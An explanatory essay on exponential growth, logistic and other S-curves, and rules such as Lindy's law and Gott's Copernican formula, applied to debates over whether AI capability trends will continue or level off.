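# Exponential growth as a rule of thumb and as a claim about a particular process

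## Exponential curves, S-curves and the claims made with them

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a fixed proportion of itself in each unit of time. Forecasters use exponential curves to extend trends in population, energy, epidemics, technology and, lately, artificial intelligence, where the curves themselves are disputed. Typically, one person shows a chart on which some measure of AI capability climbs more and more steeply, and points out that it will soon reach a level that would matter a great deal. Another answers that all exponentials eventually become S-curves, or sigmoids, in which growth slows and the line flattens, perhaps before reaching that level. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes this exchange with some irritation. Alexander sides with the person showing the chart, but he grants that the reply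 is technically true, because every growing process eventually runs into physical or practical limits.

So the two speakers may not disagree. It depends on what the first one meant by "exponential", which has one exact mathematical meaning and several looser ones.

### The equations

Write y for the quantity and y′ for its rate of change, the amount that it gains per unit of time. Growth is exponential when

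y′ = ky

for some positive constant k. A quantity that starts at y₀ then follows the curve y = y₀eᵏᵗ. The constant thing here is the ratio of y′ to y, the relative growth rate. The amount gained is anything but constant: when the quantity is three times as large, it gains three times as much per year. It follows that the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double, is always the same, namely ln 2 divided by k (roughly, 70 divided by the percentage growth per year). None of this makes exponential growth fast. A town that grows by 1% a year grows exponentially and needs about seventy years to double. In everyday speech "exponential" often means no more than "very quick", which is a different property.

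The standard S-curve is the logistic curve. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced it between 1838 and 1847 as a model of population growth, and he got it by adding a brake to the exponential:

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

L is the ceiling, the level the curve approaches and does not pass. The factor in brackets is the damping term, which slows growth as y rises. While y is small compared with L, the damping term is close to 1 and the equation is very nearly y′ = ky. A logistic curve therefore begins with approximately exponential growth, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sigmoids behaving badly*.

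An epidemic shows where a damping term could come from. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, an online post that preceded the paper by Sandberg and colleagues, assumes that everyone has the same number of friends, drawn at random from the whole population, and meets them all equally often. At the start, nearly every friend an infected person meets is still uninfected, so new cases are proportional to existing ones. Once half the population has caught the disease, only half of those meetings can produce a new case, and the growth rate relative to the number infected has dropped to half its initial value. Near the end, there is almost nobody left to infect. The post calls these assumptions very unrealistic. Real people have unequal numbers of friends, their friends know each other, and they change their behaviour during a pandemic. Different assumptions give different damping terms and therefore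 different S-curves, of which the logistic is the symmetric and most familiar one.

A ceiling does not have to be a law of nature either. The airspeed record has stood for decades at about 3,500 km/h. As Alexander understands it, ramjets had reached their limit at that speed, and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop something better. In such a case, L depends on budgets as well as engineering, and it could change.

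Every S-curve has an inflection point, where the increase per unit of time is largest. On a logistic curve, this point is at exactly half the ceiling, L. The logistic equation multiplies out to y′ = k(y − y²/L), so a plot of y′ against y is an upside-down parabola that is zero at y = 0 and y = L and highest halfway between. On the Gompertz curve, an asymmetric S-curve, the inflection point is at about 37% of the ceiling.

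The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes hyperbolic growth as y′ = kyʳ with r greater than 1. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, and y reaches infinity at a finite date. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three, and infinitely many doublings fit within two years.

### One quantity with a ceiling and one without

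Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year without limit. A second, logistic quantity also starts at 1 and has the same k, but it has a ceiling of 1,000. Its value after t years is 1,000/(1 + 999 × 2⁻ᵗ). The last two columns of the table are for the logistic quantity.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Gain over the past year | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
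| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 99% |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 15 | 97% |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 53 | 89% |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 135 | 66% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 167 | 49% |
| 11 | 2,048 | 672 | 166 | 33% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 | 87 | 11% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 28 | 3% |

After five years the unbounded quantity is 32 and the bounded one is about 31. After seven years they are 128 and about 114, a gap that a careful observer might notice, and after ten they are 1,024 and about 506, a gap that is obvious. After t years, the unbounded quantity exceeds the bounded one by a proportion of (2ᵗ − 1)/1,000, which is almost equal to the unbounded quantity divided by the ceiling. The excess is 3% in year five, 13% in year seven and 102% in year ten. An error of a few per cent in each of the first five readings would be enough to hide the ceiling, which is the basic reason why, as Sandberg and colleagues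 argue, early data carry so little information about where an S-curve will end.

In the bounded case, the point at which growth begins to slow depends on how it is measured. The percentage in the last column of the table falls from the first year, because the relative growth rate of a logistic is k(1 − y/L), which decreases as y increases. A logistic curve is therefore never exactly exponential, though it is very close at the start. The yearly gain, however, keeps rising until year ten, and the curve reaches its inflection point, at a level of 500, just before the end of that year. So for most of the first decade, an observer could truthfully report that growth was slowing in percentage terms or speeding up in absolute terms.

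Constant percentage growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal multiples, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary chart, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 500 to 1,000. Taking logarithms of both sides of y = y₀eᵏᵗ gives ln y = ln y₀ + kt, a straight line with slope k. In the example, the base-2 logarithms of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which rise by 1 each year.

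The slope on a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis is the relative growth rate. A logistic curve's relative growth rate falls continuously, so the curve bends downward throughout, with no S shape or visible inflection point. The bend is slight at first. In year five the bounded quantity is 0.04 of a doubling below the straight line, less than half a per cent of the height of a chart that runs from 1 to 1,024. By year ten it is a whole doubling below.

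### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who looks at a rising curve and says "it is exponential" may be making any of these claims:

1. The data so far fit an exponential curve.
2. The trend will continue over a stated range, up to some date or some level.
3. The process reproduces itself in proportion to its size.
4. The growth has no limit.

The four claims need different evidence, and some can be true while others are false. They are easy to confuse because the same equation can be used for all of them.

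Anyone can check whether past data fit an exponential by plotting them on a logarithmic scale and seeing whether they lie on a straight line, to within measurement error. Saying that they do is a modest claim, because the same data may also fit another curve well. In the example, the first five years of the bounded quantity match an exponential to within about 3%, so for most purposes it is correct to describe those years either as exponential growth or as the bottom of an S-curve.

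A forecast that the trend will continue is riskier, and it isn't definite until the forecaster says how far. Suppose that a forecaster doesn't know about the ceiling of 1,000 and expects the bounded quantity to keep doubling every year. She expects it to pass 100 after about 6.6 years, and it does so after about 6.8, some eight weeks late. It passes 500 a year later than she expects and 900 more than three years later. It never reaches 1,000, although she expects it to do so just before the end of year ten. She makes the same mistake about the process in every case, but whether it does any harm depends on which level she was asked about.

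The claim that a process reproduces itself in proportion to its size is a causal one: it takes y′ = ky to mean that the existing stock produces the new stock, as when bacteria divide or interest earns interest. A good exponential fit to past data doesn't prove this claim. If a company's directors raise its advertising budget by 10% every year, the budget grows exponentially because of their decisions, not because last year's advertisements produce this year's. Nor does the claim guarantee a good fit. In the simple epidemic above, a meeting between an infected and an uninfected person is as likely to spread the infection in the last week as in the first, but by then the curve of total cases is almost flat because too few uninfected people remain. Someone who says that AI progress is exponential because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors is making this kind of causal claim,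 and a chart of past progress alone cannot settle it.

A process can feed on itself without growing exponentially, because exponential growth requires it to grow in proportion to its size. In Ord's equation y′ = kyʳ, any positive r gives some self-reinforcement, but only r = 1 gives an exponential. With r = ½, the quantity grows as the square of time, which falls further and further behind any exponential. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, which is faster than any exponential.

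Almost nobody holds the remaining claim, that growth has no limit. Alexander, whose essay attacks people who expect the AI trend to flatten on cue, says that no process can keep growing forever. Ord studies models more extreme than any exponential, in which AI capability goes to infinity at a finite date, and he is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. He says the proponents of such models think a hyperbola may fit a substantial part of the path better than equally simple curves do, until some limit takes over. If that limit lay many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the model could hold only briefly and still cover an enormous range of capabilities.

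The reply that all exponentials become S-curves therefore refutes the claim that exponential growth continues forever, which hardly anyone makes. It doesn't affect whether past data fit an exponential. It isn't evidence against self-reproduction either, since the logistic equation keeps the self-reproducing term ky and multiplies it by a factor smaller than 1. It can be a strong objection to a forecast, but only if the objector also says roughly where the ceiling lies, or at least whether it is above or below the forecast level.

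## The view that all growth is bounded and should be drawn that way

Some critics object to exponential charts even though they know that hardly anyone expects growth without end. They see a curve that only climbs as part of a longer curve that eventually flattens, and they think whoever publishes the chart should show the flattening or at least say where it might begin.

### The case for drawing the ceiling

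On this view, anything that grows does so in a limited place, whether a flask, a country or the observable universe, and uses up something finite there, such as energy, raw material, customers or easy improvements that nobody has made yet. While the supply lasts, growth feeds further growth. When it runs short, the feedback turns negative because each increase leaves less for the next. For example, traders who profit from a mispriced share push its price towards the right level, which removes the opportunity, and a joke stops spreading once everyone who would repeat it has heard it.

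On this view an exponential model is incomplete because it represents what drives the growth but omits what will stop it. Defenders usually say that the curve is a local approximation and that nobody should read it as a forecast for later years. Critics answer that what happens in those years will still affect the people who rely on the curve. An investor who never considered a crash loses as much in one as an investor who predicted there would be none. Similarly, a woman who expects to be alive tomorrow because she has been alive every day so far will be right almost every time, but the rule does not help her decide whether to buy life insurance.

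A modeller could meet the critics' fairly modest request by listing the inputs that the growth depends on, estimating how fast it is consuming them and giving a wide range for the ceiling. Sometimes this works well. People who tracked the number of Wikipedia articles started with an exponential model and later found that a Gompertz curve, which levels off, was much more accurate.

The critics concede that everything humanity has managed so far might look like a flat line next to the growth that physics would allow, and they don't claim that growth will end soon. This weakens their case more than they seem to think. In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, the unbounded quantity was about twice the bounded one after ten years of doubling. If the ceiling is a million instead, the difference after ten years is 0.1%, and no reader could tell the two charts apart. Drawing the ceiling changes a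 forecast only when the ceiling is fairly close, and to know that it is close, the modeller needs facts about the particular process, not just the fact that the universe is finite.

### Price and the growth of science

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, thought he had such facts. In 1948 he was teaching applied mathematics at Raffles College in Singapore. While the college was still building its library, he had the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* from 1665 to 1850 in his home. Ekers (2009) writes in *Big and Small* that Price got the idea of exponential growth from seeing it in the stacks of volumes. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Price wrote that the number of scientific journals doubled every 10 to 15 years. Pendlebury reports in *Science's Go-Go Growth* that this pattern had held since the early 18th century.

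Price then argued that it couldn't hold for much longer. Science had already grown by five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold. In a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he wrote that another two would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". He concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, which at 10 to 15 years each comes to between 66 and 100 years.

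This is a much better argument than a general appeal to finite resources. Price could name a ceiling, the human population, and he knew roughly how far below it science stood. But the ceiling gave him only the latest possible date for growth to slow. It might slow long before then, and Price suspected that it had already begun to. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books lists the signs he pointed to: worries about recruiting enough scientists, a literature too large to manage and the size of government research budgets.

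The physicist Goodstein later argued in *The Big Crunch* (1994) that science had stopped growing exponentially around 1970. If he was right, Price's suspicion was correct, and a tighter limit ended that growth before the population limit could.

Price did not think that every process levels off when it meets a ceiling. Ekers lists three outcomes from Price's work: progress becomes chaotic, the field dies out, or a reorganisation or new technology starts another period of exponential growth. Only some bounded processes follow an S-curve. A population of bacteria that exhausts its food may collapse, and other quantities oscillate. Growth will almost certainly end, but critics who draw a smooth, flat top on their charts are making a further assumption, which they need to justify just as others need to justify an exponential.

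### An application to AI

In *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hartmann (2023) used this argument to dispute the idea of an AI takeoff, a rapid rise in AI capability from about human level to far above it. Christoph Hartmann, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, had in mind the scenario in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it reaches superintelligence.

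He saw that a distant ceiling would be no comfort, because growth that stops only when AI has used up the resources of the universe stops too late for us. So he tried to show that the ceiling lies within about an order of magnitude of the present level of human knowledge, and he listed five limits that would keep it there: computing power, algorithms, data, the pace of science and the unpredictability of the world.

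He argued mainly that more computing power is of little use without more data to train on, citing a 2022 result from the AI company DeepMind. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that developers were already training on a tenth of all books and of the internet. AI models need exponentially more data for each equal step in performance, so using the rest, a tenfold increase, would bring only a small improvement. After that, AI would have to produce new knowledge, which requires experiments, and these take time however clever the experimenter is. Simulations avoid this problem in chess or Go because a program can reproduce the whole game, but a simulation of the real world contains only what people already know about it.

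Hartmann also wrote that claiming AI will grow exponentially means claiming it will face no constraints at all, so a single constraint is enough to prove the claim wrong. Like the slogan about S-curves, this argument refutes only endless growth, which a takeoff doesn't require. His case therefore depends on whether the data limit is as low as he says.

Thomas Larsen disputed this point in the comments. He argued that scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's performance and the computing power and data that go into it, describe a particular algorithm, so they cannot show that better algorithms are impossible. Humans learn from far less data than language models do, so more efficient learning is possible. He also did not think humans were near the limit, because neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, far slower than a computer runs, and the birth canal limits the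 size of a baby's head. He agreed with Hartmann that growth would look roughly like a sigmoid, but expected it to level off far above human level.

In reply, Hartmann suggested that evolution may have done much of the training in advance, so that a child's brain doesn't start from nothing. This weakens the comparison between a child and an untrained model, but it doesn't show that present algorithms are close to the best possible. His better answer was that, however efficient the algorithm, once AI has absorbed everything people have written, it must discover the rest, and discovery is slow. Another commenter added that humans needed many generations, a growing population and many new observations to get from identifying plants to quantum physics. To keep improving exponentially, AI would have to gather and test information at an exponentially increasing rate, and neither of them could see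 how it would do that.

The nearer limit has not held so far. In the same discussion, Hartmann cited an estimate that high-quality text would run out in 2024. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that researchers kept getting past such limits by inventing new ways to generate data, though Alexander did not know how long they could continue. Larsen and Hartmann could have drawn the same S-shaped curve, since they disagreed only about the numbers on the vertical axis.

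### Growth as a stack of S-curves

If every technology levels off, long stretches of steady growth need an explanation. The usual explanation is that they consist of many S-curves, each taking over as the one before it flattens.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, give an exact version of this idea, which they use to argue that AI capabilities may soon plateau. They treat overall capability as a product of components, each following a logistic curve. Let σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which has a ceiling of 1 and reaches half of it at x = 0. With n components whose midpoints are a time α apart, capability at time x is

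f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − nα)

Their Theorem 3.1, which requires α to be at least 2, divides the history of f into three periods:

- Up to time 0, f grows like eⁿˣ, to within a constant factor.
- Between time 0 and the last midpoint, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(n − x/α)²).
- After the last midpoint, f stays between ¼ and 1.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the relative growth rate of f is the sum of the slopes of ln σ(u) for its components. Each slope is 1 − σ(u), which is close to 1 while the component is far below its ceiling, ½ at its midpoint and close to 0 once it has saturated. The relative growth rate is therefore approximately the number of components that have not yet saturated.

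Suppose there are five components with midpoints in years 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20.

| Year | Components not yet saturated | Doubling time at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9 | 1.7 months |
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.1 months |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.8 months |
| 14 | 2.0 | 4.2 months |
| 18 | 1.0 | 8.3 months |
| 22 | 0.1 | 68 months |

The doubling time lengthens throughout. Ge and colleagues write that progress continues exponentially until the final midpoint, but that the base of the exponential shrinks. Growth with a shrinking base is not strictly exponential. On a logarithmic chart, the middle period is part of an upside-down parabola.

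In the theorem, all five components are there from the start, growing at their full relative rate, and the later ones just have further to grow before they flatten. No new components arrive to replace those that flatten, so a fixed set of S-curves produces slowing growth. The slowing can be hard to see if the set is large. With fifty components, losing the first would reduce the growth rate by only 2%.

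Steady exponential growth from bounded technologies requires new ones to keep arriving. For example, a technology might have no effect until someone invents it and then multiply performance by ten as it matures. If one such technology arrives every six years, performance grows tenfold every six years on average, though unevenly. If the next one takes twelve years, the average growth rate over those twelve years is half what it was. The model that Ge and colleagues fit to AI data includes such a component, a reasoning factor that equals 1 for models without reasoning training and rises above 1 for models with it.

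All of this assumes that components multiply. Ge and colleagues find this assumption realistic for AI, since reasoning training needs a strong base model and makes that model more useful, but they say the assumption still needs substantial testing. If the components were added instead, evenly spaced S-curves of equal height would produce something close to a straight line. Sustaining an exponential would then require each new curve to be taller than the last by a constant factor.

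Particle accelerators are the classic example of exponential growth sustained by a series of bounded technologies. Ekers writes that from 1930 onwards, the energy of each type of machine grew exponentially until it reached its limit, and physicists then introduced another type. The envelope of these curves was also exponential, with energy increasing ten-billion-fold in 60 years, or tenfold every six years.

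A new component can be an institution rather than a machine. Ekers notes that as research became too expensive for individuals, it moved to institutes, then to national facilities and finally to international ones, and each move lifted a limit on resources. That series is nearly finished, because no group of funders is larger than all the world's countries.

The airspeed record rose through a series of technologies and then stopped rising. By Alexander's account, ramjets were the last of three or four generations, after propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each of those earlier technologies until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. Someone who had watched those replacements could reasonably have expected another after ramjets.

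### Whether the next curve arrives in time

A stack of S-curves can account for past growth of almost any shape, but it is little help in predicting future growth because nothing in it fixes when the next curve will start. Ge and colleagues object on these grounds that people who extend the AI trend are in effect predicting that breakthroughs will keep coming, when there is "no guarantee" that they will. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes a successor to silicon in computer hardware as conceivable but far from assured.

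Famous examples may also make the next curve look more dependable than it is. Ekers draws what he calls a rather simplified conclusion from Price: fields that failed to maintain exponential growth have died out, so all the active ones are still growing exponentially. If that is even partly true, anyone who surveys today's thriving fields sees only those that kept growing. Ekers gives a much earlier counterexample, the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device for calculating the positions of the planets. Greek craftsmen built it in about 80 BC, and the technology then disappeared for a millennium.

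In AI, the obvious candidates for missing curves are the AI winters, periods of reduced funding and interest that historians commonly date to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. Critics of trend extension cite them as proof that the flat stretch between two S-curves can last for decades. Defenders answer that neither winter lasted that long, and that both are hard to see on a graph of computer chess performance. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, during the second winter.

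The chess graph is good evidence that a field can go through a bad period without its measured performance showing it. It is weaker evidence that the next curve always comes. Chess programs benefited from faster chips, which the computer industry kept developing for customers with no interest in AI, so chess could keep improving while funding for other AI research dried up. A capability that depended on that funding might have shown a long plateau in the same years. Whether a current trend would survive another AI winter depends on who pays for what drives it and whether they would keep paying.

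## The view that a trend should be expected to continue

Forecasters often can't tell what would keep a trend going, or who would pay for it. Many then fall back on the continuation rule, a rule of thumb for expecting an observed trend to continue unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Someone who uses this rule makes no claim about why the quantity grows, and can fully agree with critics of exponential charts that growth has limits. But the rule needs some justification, because a trend that is about to stop also has a record of past growth.

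### The exponential as a local approximation

Engineers treat the force in a spring as proportional to how far the spring has stretched. This holds only for small stretches, because a spring pulled too far deforms and eventually breaks. Calculations of a baseball's path likewise assume constant gravity, although gravity weakens with height, by less than 0.002% at fifty metres. Defenders of exponential charts say that they, too, model the part of the growth they understand, and that they leave out the bend because they have no basis for predicting where it will come.

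Adding an S-curve's bend could even make the forecast worse. A modeller who doesn't know the ceiling has to guess it, and a bad guess spoils the forecast for years in which a plain exponential would have done well. People who draw S-curves also tend to put the present near the midpoint. If the process is at 1% of its ceiling, their chart leaves room for a doubling when there is room for a hundredfold increase. Defenders of the exponential would rather end the time axis at the last year they are willing to forecast.

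The critics from the previous section don't accept this, because people can still lose money when growth ends, even if the model leaves that out. They would let a modeller say that the ceiling is too far away to matter, provided the modeller explained why.

One defender of the comparison with the spring conceded that it also has a weakness. People know roughly how far a given spring can stretch before the law fails, but nobody has an equivalent theory for AI scaling laws, so "local" might mean one more year or ten.

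The person who brought up the baseball also noticed that gravity pulls the ball back to where the approximation works best, whereas exponential growth carries a quantity out of the range where the exponential holds. This happens quickly, because growing by a factor of M takes log₂M doubling times. A ceiling a thousand times higher allows only about ten more doublings. A population of 1,000 people growing at 0.9% a year would match the number of atoms in the observable universe after about 20,000 years.

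The defence therefore works for a forecast that stops well short of the ceiling, but it gives no reason to think the ceiling is far away. Someone can also accept the defence without expecting the trend to last. One defender had bet $250 that the length of tasks AI systems can do would grow more slowly than exponentially, based on reasons specific to AI rather than a fitted S-curve.

### Drivers that nobody has listed

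A more ambitious defence explains why trends might outlast the limits people find for them. In arguments about technology, someone often attributes a rising curve to a particular driver, and sceptics correctly argue that this driver has a limit. Then something neither side expected takes over, and the quantity they cared about keeps rising. For example, processor clock speeds stalled, but computing performance stayed on an exponential path until at least 2017.

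Defenders of the continuation rule think the drivers that anyone can list are only part of a trend's cause. Often a broader force, such as the money to be made from a better product, leads people to look for a replacement when one driver stops working. Forecasters can describe an obstacle in detail because it already exists, but the way around it may not have been invented yet. Forecasts that add up the known drivers and their limits therefore tend to predict the end of a trend too early. If so, people who extend curves for bad reasons could still be right more often than their reasoning justifies.

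The defenders ask only that forecasters give the rule some weight, which can change a forecast considerably. Suppose an analysis of known drivers gives a 10% chance that a trend will reach some level, and extending the curve gives 80%. A forecaster who puts a quarter of the weight on the curve arrives at 27.5%, almost three times the first figure.

Defenders of this view expect a curve to continue only roughly, with faster and slower periods. They also acknowledge that there may be few data points, and that the measured quantity may not move in step with the one people care about. Some processes have obvious bounds. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and a baby that kept growing at its initial exponential rate would weigh trillions of pounds by age ten. Physical limits always exist, but the defenders ignore any limit that a trend would reach only after changing almost everything of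 interest.

One can challenge the rule by asking for which reference class of trends it has performed well, and how well. Someone who relied heavily on it in 2009 might have mispredicted Spanish GDP for the next ten years. Nails are a longer-running example. Successive inventions cut the cost of making them by more than 90%, but that cost has risen slightly since the middle of the 20th century.

These cases count against the argument about unseen drivers. Spaniards presumably wanted economic growth as much as computer users wanted faster chips, and people would still buy cheaper nails, but a strong incentive doesn't ensure that a replacement driver exists. The argument is more convincing where people also have many ways to make progress, which may be true of computing and is less clearly true of nails.

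Nobody in this exchange counted the rule's successes and failures. People remember the trends that surprised them by continuing, so a list of famous examples will make the rule look more reliable than it is. A fair test would pick trends at some past date, without regard to what happened later, and follow all of them. Without such a test, it is open to argument whether the default should be to expect a trend to continue or to bend. One forecaster leans slightly towards expecting trends to bend early, while granting that this has produced some big misses, and thinks that facts about the particular process should usually outweigh either default.

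### Lindy's law

In his essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tries to put a number on the default expectation that a trend will continue. He makes fun of forecasters who kept expecting solar power and falling birth rates to change course, but he doesn't recommend extending every curve. He says the best method is to understand the process, as a good engineer and a good economist could have done for the airspeed record. This is harder for AI because forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost, but don't know why scaling laws hold or whether they might suddenly fail.

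For a process that is a complete mystery, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule that something should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. He imagines a walker who knows nothing about geysers and passes one with a sign dating its last eruption to 100,000 years ago. An eruption in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence. If the sign instead dated the last eruption to ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour would seem likely.

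*Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) turns this intuition into a formula. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, started from the argument in astronomy that the universe has few special places and many ordinary ones, so an observer is probably in an ordinary one. He applied the same reasoning to time.

Suppose that an observer comes across something at a random moment in its total life, T. Its age at that moment, a, is then equally likely to be any fraction of T. For it to last at least x more years, T must be at least a + x, so a can be at most the fraction a/(a + x) of T. The chances are therefore:

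- a/(a + x) that it lasts at least x more years
- x/(a + x) that it ends within x years

The chance of an eruption in the next hour is about one in 900 million for the first geyser and 60/70, or 86%, for the second.

Gott had thought of this in 1969, while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that there was a 50% chance he was seeing it in the middle half of its existence, in which case its remaining life would be between a third and three times its age, or from two years and eight months to 24 years. It came down twenty years later. For a 95% range, the factor of three becomes 39. Humans are 200,000 years old, so the 95% range for them is between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

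Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary, so it was seven years old when he wrote. He puts the chance that it ends within two more years at 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. This assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting beyond a given time falls as a power of that time. He writes of this assumption, "what does this even mean in the case of AI? I don't know".

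### What the 22% depends on

The formula's result depends entirely on the trend's age, and therefore on when the trend began. The table applies it to four possible starting dates. Alexander also mentions 2017. The last date in the table is when OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which was trained to work through a problem in steps before answering.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of lasting ten more years |
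|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 years | 11% | 62% |
| 2017, the transformer | 9 years | 18% | 47% |
| 2019, the "scaling era" | 7 years | 22% | 41% |
| September 2024, reasoning models | 1.7 years | 54% | 14% |

Lindy's law doesn't determine which of these dates to use. Alexander says that a trend's age should be measured from its last change of shape, but people disagree about when that was. If reasoning models made progress faster, the relevant trend is less than two years old, and anyone who believes this should expect another change quite soon. That change could be another speedup, so part of the 22% covers futures in which AI improves faster than before.

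Alexander uses the phrase "on average" when he states the law, but the formula gives a median, so half of all seven-year-old trends would last at least seven more years. One in ten would last at least 63 more years and one in a hundred at least 693, and these long survivors make the mean infinite. Caves, a critic of Gott's rule, states in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that the mean is finite only if the chance of lasting at least T falls faster than 1/T. Under Gott's rule it falls as 1/T. If each trend's further life were capped at 100 years, the mean would be 19 years. With a cap of 1,000 years it would be 35, and each further tenfold increase in the cap would add about 16.

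A different Pareto distribution would make the mean further life equal the age. The chance that a trend of age a lasts x more years would then be the square of a/(a + x). For a seven-year-old trend, the chance of ending within two years would rise from 22% to 40%, and the median further life would drop from seven years to 2.9. Both versions fit the statement that things last on average about as long again, but they give very different forecasts.

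In a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander uses the law to answer people who think that human-level AI needs another breakthrough as big as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the law gives a median wait of nine years for its successor. It also gives a one in four chance that the wait is at most a third of the transformer's age, or three years. He expects the successor sooner than the law predicts because the number of AI researchers is growing. This adjustment is sensible, but it means that he too stops treating AI as a complete mystery once he knows something relevant about it.

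### When the age of a thing predicts its future

The physicist Carlton Caves thought Gott had proved something trivial and then used it to make predictions that didn't follow. About half the people at a baseball game are in the first half of their lives, but this does not give a 60-year-old in the crowd an even chance of living to 120.

Gott's reasoning holds for someone who finds a thing in progress and doesn't know its age. Once the observer knows the age, as Caves shows, the random moment of arrival stops mattering. What matters is how long such things last in general, with every duration shorter than the present age struck out. Let Q(T) be the chance that something of this kind lasts at least T. One that has already reached age a will last x more years with a probability of

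Q(a + x)/Q(a)

This equals a/(a + x) at every age only if Q(T) is proportional to 1/T, which does not follow from assuming a random observer.

Gott had also endorsed a second derivation, which uses Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, also found an error in this derivation. It ignores that an observer who arrives at a random time is more likely to find something long-lived in progress, because long-lived things are in progress for longer. When Caves corrected this, Gott's rule again followed only from the same special distribution of lifetimes.

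His counterexamples are cases where everyone knows not to use the rule. In one, a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes and sees that it has run for 20. The formula gives a two-thirds chance that the gas is at least ten minutes away, but the prisoner knows that it is exactly ten minutes away. In another, an excited atom with an average life of 20 minutes is as likely to decay in the next minute whether it has existed for one minute or fifteen, so its age gives no information about how much longer it will last.

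Caves also collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of doing so, which gave him an expected gain of $3,000 from the six bets. Gott declined, saying the rule applied to a dog picked at random from the list. By June 2008, all six dogs had died.

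Gott tested the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. *Space Longevity* reports that his 95% ranges were correct for 94.55% of them, with one case still undecided. The match is impressive, but it doesn't answer Caves's objection, because the sample included every leader in power on one day, however long each had served, and Caves agrees that the rule should work for such a sample. A harder test would use only leaders who had already been in power for decades. In his count, Gott also assumed that no leader would serve past the age of 100, so he relied on knowing how long people live.

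Caves still calls the rule the best bet when nobody can identify any time scale, meaning any length of time that matters to how long the thing will last. Alexander recommends Lindy's law only for true ignorance, which is much the same condition. They would therefore disagree about AI only if one of them saw a time scale there that the other didn't. Alexander himself mentions one, writing that forecasters who study AI closely think developers can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years.

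Caves suggests using such partial knowledge by giving something of age T a yearly chance of ending equal to (1/T)(T/τ)^β, where τ is the time scale and β sets how much the time scale matters. This is Gott's rule when β is 0, and the risk is the same at every age when β is 1. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993. With a time scale of 60 years, its chance of lasting another 123 years is 50% for β = 0, 31% for β = ½ and 13% for β = 1.

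If a seven-year-old AI trend had a time scale of five years, a figure chosen only for illustration, its chance of ending within two years would be 22%, 27% or 33% for the same values of β, and its chance of lasting at least seven more years would be 50%, 38% or 25%. Knowing the time scale changes the seven-year forecast a lot but the two-year forecast only modestly, and the choice of starting date affects the two-year forecast more than the time scale does.

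Some readers of Alexander's essay doubted that people come across trends at random moments. More people hear about a trend as it grows, so a typical observer may discover it late. If the number of people who discover a trend doubles every year until it ends, about half of them discover it in its final year. Anyone who takes up AI forecasting because AI is suddenly in the news has reason to worry that they are late.

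### Who owes an explanation

Alexander mainly uses Lindy's law to decide who has to defend their forecast. He questions people who claim that AI capabilities will never reach some frightening level. If they have a model of AI progress, he asks what it assumes about data centres and algorithms, and why it differs from forecasters' existing models. If they treat AI as a black box, he asks why their forecast differs from the one Lindy's law implies.

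Critics reply that the law also needs to be justified, because it holds for things whose lifetimes follow the right Pareto distribution, and nobody has shown that growth trends do. To decide whether AI progress is that sort of process, a forecaster would have to know whether it is approaching a limit, which the law was supposed to make unnecessary. On this view, the 22% figure suggests a precision that the forecaster's knowledge doesn't support.

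Defenders answer that people have to form expectations even when they know very little. If an alien says it is 100 years old, nobody should assume it is about to die, though that would be a reasonable assumption about a human. The law gives a starting point, and anyone with better information can state that information and adjust the forecast. Defenders also think that people can easily mislead themselves with a story about why a trend must end, so it helps to know what the forecast would have been without the story.

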